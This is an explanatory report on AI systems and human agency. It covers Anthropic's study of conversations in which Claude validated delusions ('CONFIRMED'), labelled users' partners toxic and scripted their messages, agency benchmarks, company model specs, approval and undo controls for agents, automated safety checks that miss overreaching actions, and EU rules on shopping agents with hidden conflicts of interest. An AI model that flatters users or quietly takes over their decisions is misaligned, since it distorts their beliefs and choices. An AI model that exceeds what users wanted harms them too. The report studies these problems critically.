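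A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these harms.

### How Claude graded the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Clio, a tool that has language models read the conversations and shows people only totals and summaries. They applied it to conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

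1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations that were almost certainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three harms.
3. Opus then described what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone word for word.

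The table gives examples of each grade, with approximate frequencies from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Potential harm to | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude leaves a minor error uncorrected (1 in 60) | Claude validates a questionable belief (1 in 245) | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values (1 in 70) | Claude becomes the judge of right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude (1 in 2,100) |
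| Actions | The user asks for direction on minor decisions (1 in 47) | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

At the severe rate for beliefs, 0.076%, a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. The severe rates for value judgements and actions would give about 48,000 and 17,000, though some conversations would be counted in more than one total.

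The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the harms. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The rate of potential harm tended to rise with the severity of four other features of a conversation. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and severe emotional attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200. Severe dependence on Claude for daily life appeared in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority, with some users calling it "Master", in 1 in 3,900. But Opus graded these features and the potential harm from the same transcript, so it may have graded a conversation worse on one because the other sounded alarming.

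### What people asked for

When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too strongly and seldom by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. It also wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, over 50 to 100 exchanges, and told them, for example, to wait three or four hours before sending the next one.

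Users generally sought these answers and seldom pushed back. Anthropic concludes that the problem comes from people "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude going along with it. This describes someone who asks for a script fairly well, but it fits less well when someone asks "am I crazy?" That is a sensible question from a person who may really want to know, and Claude answers it badly by replying "CONFIRMED".

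Klenk's later account of manipulation also places more responsibility on the product. On this account, if Claude agrees because training rewarded agreeable answers, and not from any aim of showing people reasons, its agreement is manipulative even though nobody intended it and the user asked.

### How reliable are the rates?

Opus's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case graded as severe still counts as a success. Moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, so even a low rate of such errors can inflate the severe count. For beliefs, Opus graded about 6,100 conversations in the sample moderate and 1,150 severe. If there were really 6,100 moderate cases and Opus had graded a tenth of them as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. The first filter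 had the opposite effect, because it missed a little over a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it used its own model to grade the conversations. It has an interest in low rates, and outsiders can't check the grades because they can't see the transcripts. The researchers published their grading instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis. Rates could differ a good deal for other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different users.

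The study provides less evidence of actual harm. Opus found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and that they had acted against their values in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Experiments can test for harm more directly. In one by Cheng and colleagues, which Sharma and colleagues cite, talking to a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a personal conflict.

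### Users liked the risky conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had actually made a distorted value judgement or acted against their values. But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings.

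The drop in approval is partly a result of the method, because Opus identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret. The high ratings for potentially harmful conversations don't have this problem, but they apply to whole conversations, so users may have liked the patience or the writing rather than the bad advice. It is also unknown how they would have rated a more candid reply.

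Even so, a company that tunes its product on approval collects the ratings too early. Someone who asks for a break-up message can rate it before sending it and may not regret it until the next day. Asking again a week later would catch some of that regret, but it wouldn't help with false beliefs, because someone who still thinks their colleagues are spying on them will still be grateful to the chatbot that agreed. To find those cases, a company has to check whether the answers were true.

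Ratings like these contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but companies usually train on more than raw ratings. Many use a preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer and supplies a reward during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answer the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets. The share of harmful answers among those selected hardly changed as the sets grew, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage them. Training on its scores alone probably wouldn't fix the problem.

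An obvious remedy is to reward answers that support the user's own judgement, but those are hard to recognise automatically. The grading software in this test sometimes scored identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A chatbot trained with such a grader could learn to add the phrase without changing anything else in its answers.

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm increased between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within the riskiest subjects.

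Part of the increase may come from what people choose to rate. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 40 risky ones and 400 complaints about faulty answers. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 800 and the risky share rises from 4% to 5%, without any change in how the chatbot treats people. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

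### HumanAgencyBench

Repeating the Claude study requires access to private conversations, but outsiders can test models with artificial ones. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they argue support people's agency.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
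| Avoiding value manipulation | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph full of information | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and says they will act on its answer | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for help in working out an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
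| Maintaining social boundaries | Asks the model to be, for example, their partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote and screened the prompts, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored each answer by starting at 10 points and deducting for faults. For example, when a student asked for help with a statistics problem but didn't want a direct explanation, a model lost 7 points for giving the full answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

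No company did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But Anthropic's models came last on avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's.

Newer models weren't reliably better. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% and the later Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7%. On asking clarifying questions, 12 older models scored below 10%, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%. Those three are the newest models in the published results and all date from the summer of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to today's products.

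Some of the scores depend on debatable judgements. A model that tells a palindrome lover how much money they are giving up loses points if o3 decides it is steering them, though a good friend might well mention the money. People disagree about such cases too. When 468 online workers scored a sample of the answers, o3 agreed with their average more closely than individual workers agreed with the average of the others. The benchmark also tests only a single reply, whereas many of the worst Claude conversations lasted dozens of exchanges. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

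### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models, in published documents, to respect people's judgement. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone needs working code and doesn't want to learn programming. This condition is close to the test that Prunkl takes from Christman.

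OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under the spec, the model also shouldn't take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it, though users can ask it to argue for one.

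A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) deals with a problem much like that of the messages Claude's users regretted. Someone who wants to send an angry email might regret it later. A model that only follows the instruction or tries to please doesn't help them see this, but one that decides what they "really" want replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI asks the model to mention what the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, without treating its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

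This works well for a single email, because answering one question before sending takes little effort. It is less clear what the model should do when someone asks for the fiftieth message to the same partner, has heard the question many times and just wants the text. The model would be tiresome if it asked again and paternalistic if it refused. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that many of the new examples in the new Spec have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in hard cases.

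Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. This respects people's choices, but the people who depend most on a chatbot may be the first to tell it to stop asking questions. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Users therefore can't assume that a chatbot will behave as its maker's document describes, and an independent test of long conversations would be more informative than either document.

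### Anthropic's usage dashboard

Sharma and colleagues suggested that AI assistants could periodically check in with users about how they use the assistant. In July 2026 Anthropic released a test version of a similar feature. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a settings page that summarises the topics and types of task a person has brought to Claude over the past 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, and when they use it most. At launch the page didn't show the total time spent, but Anthropic promised to add that soon.

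The page sometimes shows users questions, such as which task they want to keep doing themselves even though Claude would be faster. They can discuss their answer with Claude. They can also set quiet hours or schedule a break reminder, both of which they can dismiss. The page also shows observations about how they work, such as that they often rewrite Claude's email drafts in their own voice.

Anthropic's announcement includes no data on whether the feature changes users' habits or improves their decisions. The company could find out by offering it to a random half of users and asking both halves some months later which uses of Claude they regretted.

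Claude Reflect may have only a modest effect, because people have to open the settings and switch on Claude's memory to get a report, and those who rely on Claude most may be the least inclined to look. The page can also suggest new ways to use Claude, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude Reflect is basically Spotify Wrapped crossed with Digital Wellbeing* (2026). A user who came to see whether they should cut back might instead find more uses for it.

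The privacy rules further limit the report, which leaves out incognito chats and any conversation connected to a health tool, and covers sensitive conversations only in general terms. This is sensible because someone else might see the screen, but a person who has let Claude write every message to their partner for three months might learn only that they often discuss relationships.

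## Approving, interrupting and undoing the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can send a message for its user, whereas the users who regretted messages written by Claude had pressed "send" themselves. Suppose a self-employed plumber asks an agent to tidy a folder of 400 files, remove the duplicates and email the year's invoices to an accountant. The plumber can set permissions and edit the plan before the agent starts. During the work they can approve steps, interrupt or take over, and afterwards they can try to undo the result.

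### From permissions to undo

Permissions determine what an agent can access and when it has to ask for approval. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has three modes, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. In Manual, Claude asks before it acts. In Auto, an automated check reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. In Skip, Claude acts without asking and without the automated check. Users can also set a single tool, such as the one that sends email, to "Always ask", which is meant to work in every mode. With that setting, the plumber could let the sorting run in Auto and still see the email before it was sent.

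Typing a limit into the chat is easier than setting a separate rule, but less reliable. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the automated check treats an instruction like "don't send anything until I've looked" as a reason to block an action. But the software doesn't save the instruction as a rule and can lose it when condensing a long conversation. The limit then lapses without the user having changed it, as with the feed setting that Meta kept resetting. Anthropic recommends a separate "deny" rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

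A plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent changes anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude reads files and proposes what to do, but normally can't edit them until the user approves the plan. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor, ask for a different one, or accept it and still approve each edit. If the plan for the folder included "delete duplicates, keep the newest copy", the plumber could change it to "move duplicates to a separate folder".

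When a user approves a single step, the agent stops at, say, "move 38 files to Invoices", and the user allows or denies it. Users can also interrupt an agent while it is working. Cowork shows its progress and lets users redirect it in the middle of a task. Taking over goes further, because the user does part of the work and then hands the task back. OpenAI offered this in ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, and recommended on its help page that users take over to enter sensitive information instead of typing it into the chat.

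Undo is the least complete of these controls. Claude Code saves the state of the user's files before each prompt, and the user can later rewind the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic notes that rewinding files reverses only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools. It doesn't reverse changes made by shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), which agents often use to move and delete files. If Claude Code tidied the folder with such commands, rewinding would leave every file in its new place.

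### Actions that can't be undone

Better software could make more of an agent's actions reversible, but it can't make a recipient forget an email they have read. Payments, permanent deletions and leaked passwords are similarly hard to undo. Asking for the user's approval is therefore most useful just before an irreversible step, where a mistake would be permanent. For other steps, users can often rely on undo, and a mistake takes only the time needed to notice and reverse it.

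Current products partly follow this logic. Cowork asks before permanently deleting files in every mode. The browser extension Claude in Chrome won't make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything, and always asks before entering sensitive information into a website, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the cloud browser is designed to ask before any action that may be hard to undo or creates a financial, legal or other commitment. At launch, it can't sign in to websites or make payments.

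Cowork's deletion prompt doesn't cover "computer use", in which Claude clicks and types on the user's own screen, so the plumber would lose that protection by letting Claude operate the file manager. The Chrome extension's lists of actions that always need consent or that Claude won't take don't include sending an email. Yet Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives sending messages as an example of a mistake that is hard to undo, and advises people to switch to Manual for it, which the plumber has to know in advance.

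If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, nearly all prompts would disappear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 steps would ask four times. The figure is rough, because Claude classified the actions and saw each one in isolation. Also, nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

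Reversibility can't be the only test, because some irreversible actions are harmless, such as sending an email that says "thanks, got it." Misfiling 400 documents is reversible, but it could still lead to a tax penalty for the plumber if nobody noticed until after the deadline. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) grades decisions by risk instead. It proposes that AI handle routine, low-risk tasks alone, that a person supervise the AI's proposals at moderate risk, and that a person make the final decision at high risk. A sensible rule would use both measures and prompt the user when an action is hard to reverse and a mistake would matter.

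### How carefully people read prompts

Claude Code used to ask users to approve most edits and commands by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission prompts switched off.

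A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were safe and useful. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they don't approve every request, but they may reject a plan just because they have thought of a better one. Researchers can measure attention only if they know which prompts users should have rejected.

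Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers.

1. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.
2. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.
3. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, and Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands.

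The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check stopped 89%.

People might well read more carefully when their own files are at stake. The testers had nothing to lose by approving, and no reason to know the project well. Anthropic published the result when announcing that it was replacing prompts with the automated check, which also makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, since the setting didn't change. Part of the fall could still reflect which testers reached the later prompts, because those who click without reading may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

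If people give plans more thought than single commands, products should keep showing plans. In Manual mode, the older version of Claude in Chrome shows a plan listing the websites Claude will visit and the approach it will take. The newer version, which is replacing it, may ask a question or two before starting work, then asks for approval before each action. The plumber would therefore see many small requests instead of a plan in which "email 60 invoices to the wrong address" might stand out.

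### When fewer prompts protect better

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one of the actions is harmful. Reading each prompt properly takes 30 seconds, so reading all of them would take an hour and 40 minutes. The user has the patience to read ten properly, spread over the day, and approves the rest unread. The chance of catching the harmful action is then 10 in 200, or 5%.

The app could ask for approval less often and let the other actions go ahead without it. The table compares dropping prompts at random with using a filter that keeps the prompt for the harmful action 90% of the time.

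| Prompts a day | Chance of spotting the harmful action if asked about it | Overall chance with random dropping | Overall chance with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 5% | 5% (nothing dropped) |
| 50 | 20% | 5% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 90% |

Dropping approval prompts at random doesn't improve protection, because the user checks a larger share of the remaining prompts but the harmful one is less likely to be among them. Any filter that picks out harmful actions better than chance does improve protection, until the list is down to ten prompts. At that point the user is already reading every prompt, so cutting more only makes it more likely that the harmful one is left out.

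Real attention won't follow such a neat rule, but in general, fewer prompts protect users better if the chance that a harmful action stays on the shorter list, multiplied by the chance of spotting it there, exceeds the chance of spotting it on the full list. If a user would catch 40% of harmful actions on the full list and 50% on a short one, the filter has to keep more than 80% of them. A careful user can therefore lose protection when an app reduces its prompts.

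The testers' results are less encouraging. If a short list kept people catching dangerous commands at the early rate of 17% instead of 5%, it would catch more overall as long as it included the dangerous command more than about 29% of the time. But even a list that always included it would leave 83% of dangerous commands uncaught. Shortening the list isn't enough if people approve most of what remains, so the prompts also have to make clearer what is at stake. "Send 60 invoices to an address you have never used?" would probably get more attention than a line of code.

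The automated check adds protection for actions that no longer produce a prompt. In the test, it stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

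The check does worse on ambiguous instructions. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "tidy" a folder could lead to the same mistake, because it could mean deleting old files or only moving them. The user is the best judge of which is meant, which is a reason to keep asking. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

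### Do experienced users watch instead?

A more favourable explanation is that people who stop approving each step have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's usage study, published in February 2026 when Manual was still the default, supports this to some extent. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

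The increase in interruptions suggests that these users haven't simply stopped paying attention, but it may not mean that they supervise more. Someone who is asked to approve every step can correct Claude by refusing a prompt. With the prompts off, interrupting is the main way left to correct it. For example, a user might object in nine turns out of 100, four times by refusing a prompt and five times by interrupting. After switching the prompts off, the same user might interrupt nine times without being any more watchful.

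The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. The most common, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% people had got enough help to carry on alone. People who interrupt for these reasons are sensibly looking after their own goals, but this doesn't show that they notice harmful actions in time.

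The experienced users were also unusually active. The study included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may have given Claude harder tasks that needed more correction.

The two accounts are compatible, because people can stop reading prompts and still notice when the work is going wrong. The research lacks a version of the tester experiment for watching, in which researchers plant a harmful step in a task that people are supervising and record how many interrupt the agent before it completes the step.

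Even a user who watches closely would be too late to stop some steps. If the agent files invoices by month when the plumber wanted them by customer, the plumber can notice after a few files and stop it, but an email is sent at once. Cowork and ChatGPT's cloud browser can also keep working after the user has left, so there may be nobody watching, though ChatGPT's browser is designed to pause when it needs confirmation.

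Agents can make up for some of this by stopping to ask. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight. According to its current documentation, however, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without clarifying questions, though Claude still asks when the user's instructions rely on its asking. This setting suits a user who has specified everything, but the plumber hasn't said what counts as a duplicate.

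### Grading agents by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by the user's role, which changes when the user moves from approving actions to watching them. Anthropic summarises their scheme as five levels, from a user who acts as operator to one who is only an observer. An agent's level is separate from its ability, so a very capable agent can be at a low level if its user directs every step.

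The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry places OpenAI's agent at levels 2 to 4, which shows how hard it is to assign a product a single level. The user and the agent could pass control back and forth (level 2), the agent could ask for feedback (level 3), and in some cases it could go ahead if the user gave none (level 4). The agent also had a "watch mode" that required the user's oversight for sensitive tasks.

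The level can therefore change within one job. The plumber might let the agent sort the files on its own, discuss with it which invoices belong to which year, and approve the email personally. Labelling the whole product level 4 would give the plumber little idea whether the agent could send the email without approval, which is what the plumber most needs to know.

### What a good way to step in requires

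*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. An emergency stop ends the process and may require an awkward restart, so people hesitate to use it. An intervention changes the system's behaviour for a limited time or in one case, and the system stays ready to resume. Herrmann's example is automatic braking in lorries, which can react when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the system off when this happens and forget to switch it on again. A better button would suspend the braking system briefly, then restore it and signal that it was back on.

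Herrmann's requirements for such controls include three that bear directly on agents.

- Users must be able to see who is in control before, during and after an intervention. So must anyone else it affects.
- The control must be as quick to reach and as easy to use as an emergency stop.
- Users must be able to end the intervention quickly and undo its effects, as well as the effects of what the system did.

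Herrmann derives these requirements from established design principles and says that no empirical studies have yet produced such requirements. They are still useful for finding faults. Claude Code shows its current mode in a status bar, which tells users how much it will check with them. But if the plumber moves three files by hand while an agent is still sorting, the plumber also needs to know whether the agent has paused and whether it will move the files back.

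A quick shortcut can cause trouble if it does different things at different times. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches modes, including out of plan mode. But when Claude is waiting for a decision on its plan, Shift+Tab approves the plan. Users who want to leave without approving it have to press Escape first. Someone who presses Shift+Tab in a hurry to leave could start work they didn't want.

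Whether a user's choice should lapse or last depends on whether they want an exception or a rule. This explains the apparent conflict between Herrmann, who insists that interventions should lapse, and the Dutch ruling on Meta, which required a choice of feed to last. Claude in Chrome offers both in a single prompt, with the options "Allow this time only" and "Allow all for this website". Herrmann suggests changing the system permanently if someone keeps making the same exception. That works well for a filing mistake the plumber corrects every month, but it is riskier for approvals, because a person who has clicked "allow" 40 times may choose the permanent option just to stop the questions.

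Designers can make actions easier to undo by delaying the moment they become final. An agent could move duplicates to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, and save the email to the accountant as a draft. The plumber could then review the finished work once, with the recipient and the attached invoices on one screen. Under Anthropic's safety guide, users are responsible for every message Claude sends for them, including those from scheduled tasks that run while they are away, so the plumber has good reason to open the draft before sending it.

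## The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act: the three features as legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves which approval settings their agents offer. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would give consumers a choice of settings whenever an agent buys things for them. It would also ban manipulative interfaces and require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU can still change any part of the proposal.

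### What the AI Act already covers

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned two kinds of harmful manipulation since 2 February 2025. A practice breaks the first ban, in Article 5(1)(a), only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below the level of consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
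3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), applies when an AI system exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, even if it uses no manipulative technique. The aim or effect must again be to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's recitals mention people in extreme poverty, but it is unclear whether lonely users of a companion app would qualify.

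Ordinary product design usually fails to meet at least one condition. The weeping mascot is a drawing, not an AI system. GPT-4o's flattery was a side effect of training, so OpenAI could deny that it was purposeful. The "one more thing" reply kept people chatting for an extra 82 seconds, which is hardly significant harm. A companion that threatens suicide when its user tries to leave is more likely to meet all the conditions.

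Small financial losses are also hard to bring under the article. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells a million customers that a kettle is almost sold out, and each pays €12 too much. The total loss is €12 million, but no single customer loses much. A regulator could argue that the article also covers harm to groups, but that would be ambitious.

Most of the harm the new proposal addresses seems to be of this kind. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses each year, including the value of consumers' time. That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people.

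Article 50 of the AI Act, on transparency, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists the Act's transparency obligations among those now in effect. Telling people they are dealing with an AI does little against an AI companion's farewell tactics, and it wouldn't tell a shopper that a seller is paying the company behind their shopping agent.

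### Article 10: a general ban and a blacklist

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission says the directive predates the attention economy, personalisation and subscription-based digital services. Each member state had to write the directive into its own law, whereas the new regulation would apply directly in all 27. The regulation's chapter on digital fairness contains the new duties, and breaching any of them would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice.

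Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or from materially distorting consumers' economic behaviour in other ways. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, not only platforms, and would close the gap left by Article 25's exceptions.

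A regulator wouldn't need to establish that a practice involves an AI system or significant harm, and might not need to define manipulation. Under the 2005 directive, a practice materially distorts economic behaviour if it appreciably impairs a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision.

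Someone who keeps an account because of the weeping mascot, or stays in a chat to hear one more thing, has therefore taken such a decision. The regulator would still have to show that the design impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. A companion app's provider could also argue that the character's words are content, not part of the interface.

Ten dark patterns would be unlawful in all circumstances, so a regulator would only have to show that a company used one. They are part of a longer blacklist of 62 practices, according to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Dolejš and Domínguez de Olazábal give these examples of the dark patterns:

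- fake notifications;
- repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision;
- deliberately complicated ways to refuse;
- creating the impression that a product is scarce;
- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice;
- making the highlighted option look like the only one.

The mascot comes close to the fifth, although its user is deleting an account and not turning down an offer.

The Commission could add patterns to the list through delegated acts, which can change non-essential parts of a law without a new one being passed. This power would be useful against companies that change a banned design just enough to fall outside the ban. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether a new outright ban is too essential to leave to the Commission.

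### Articles 26 and 27: agents that buy things

Article 26 applies to traders that offer consumers an "automated system", meaning software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as entering a contract, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the definition includes both a retailer's own shopping assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. Dolejš reports that the definition could also include simple rule-based tools, and that it still applies when the user approves every purchase. The article excludes financial services.

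On first use, consumers would have to choose one of three settings:

1. confirm every contract the agent proposes;
2. confirm only some contracts, according to criteria they set, such as a maximum price;
3. confirm none.

Consumers could change the setting at any time, and the trader would have to send them a lasting record of their choice. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to give the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. There would be no default, so a company couldn't start everyone on the third setting.

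Suppose a woman uses an agent for household shopping. In one month it proposes coffee, a kettle and a washing machine, and the kettle's seller pays the agent's provider a commission. Choosing the second setting means she wants to confirm any purchase over €100.

| Purchase | Confirm all | Confirm over €100 | Confirm none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, €14 | Asks | Buys | Buys |
| Kettle, €45, with a commission | Discloses the commission and asks | Discloses the commission and asks | Discloses the commission and asks |
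| Washing machine, €480 | Asks | Asks | Buys |

Under Article 26(4)(b), the agent always needs her confirmation before buying the kettle. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, whatever setting the consumer chose. Dolejš cites the law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission's impact assessment draws on, as saying that the duty to inform should stop agents from becoming "double agents".

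This is probably the best idea in the proposal, because it requires an override when there is a reason for distrust that the shopper can't see. It also gives companies a reason to avoid conflicts of interest. As Legal 500 points out, an agent funded by subscriptions could buy without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask before each purchase.

The rule could work badly if nearly every seller paid commission, because the agent would then ask about nearly everything, even on the third setting, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. The content of the request would matter too, since "Sponsored" is easy to ignore, while "the seller pays us €4 for this, and another shop has the same kettle for €39" gives her a reason to refuse.

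A retailer always has an interest in selling its own goods, so on a strict reading of the conflict rule, its assistant could never buy anything without asking the user. The recitals give a merchant's product preferences as an example of a conflict, which suggests that the Commission had such cases in mind, but the final text should make this clear.

The second setting suits most household shopping, but a price limit alone is a crude filter. A coffee subscription at €14 a month stays under the €100 limit, yet costs €336 over two years. She would need a separate criterion for subscriptions, which she could set only if the provider offered that option.

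With the third setting, she may not hear about the washing machine until she is told the delivery date. According to the recitals, people keep their consumer rights even if they let the agent buy without confirmation. EU law lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, so she could send the machine back, but she might have to pay for collection.

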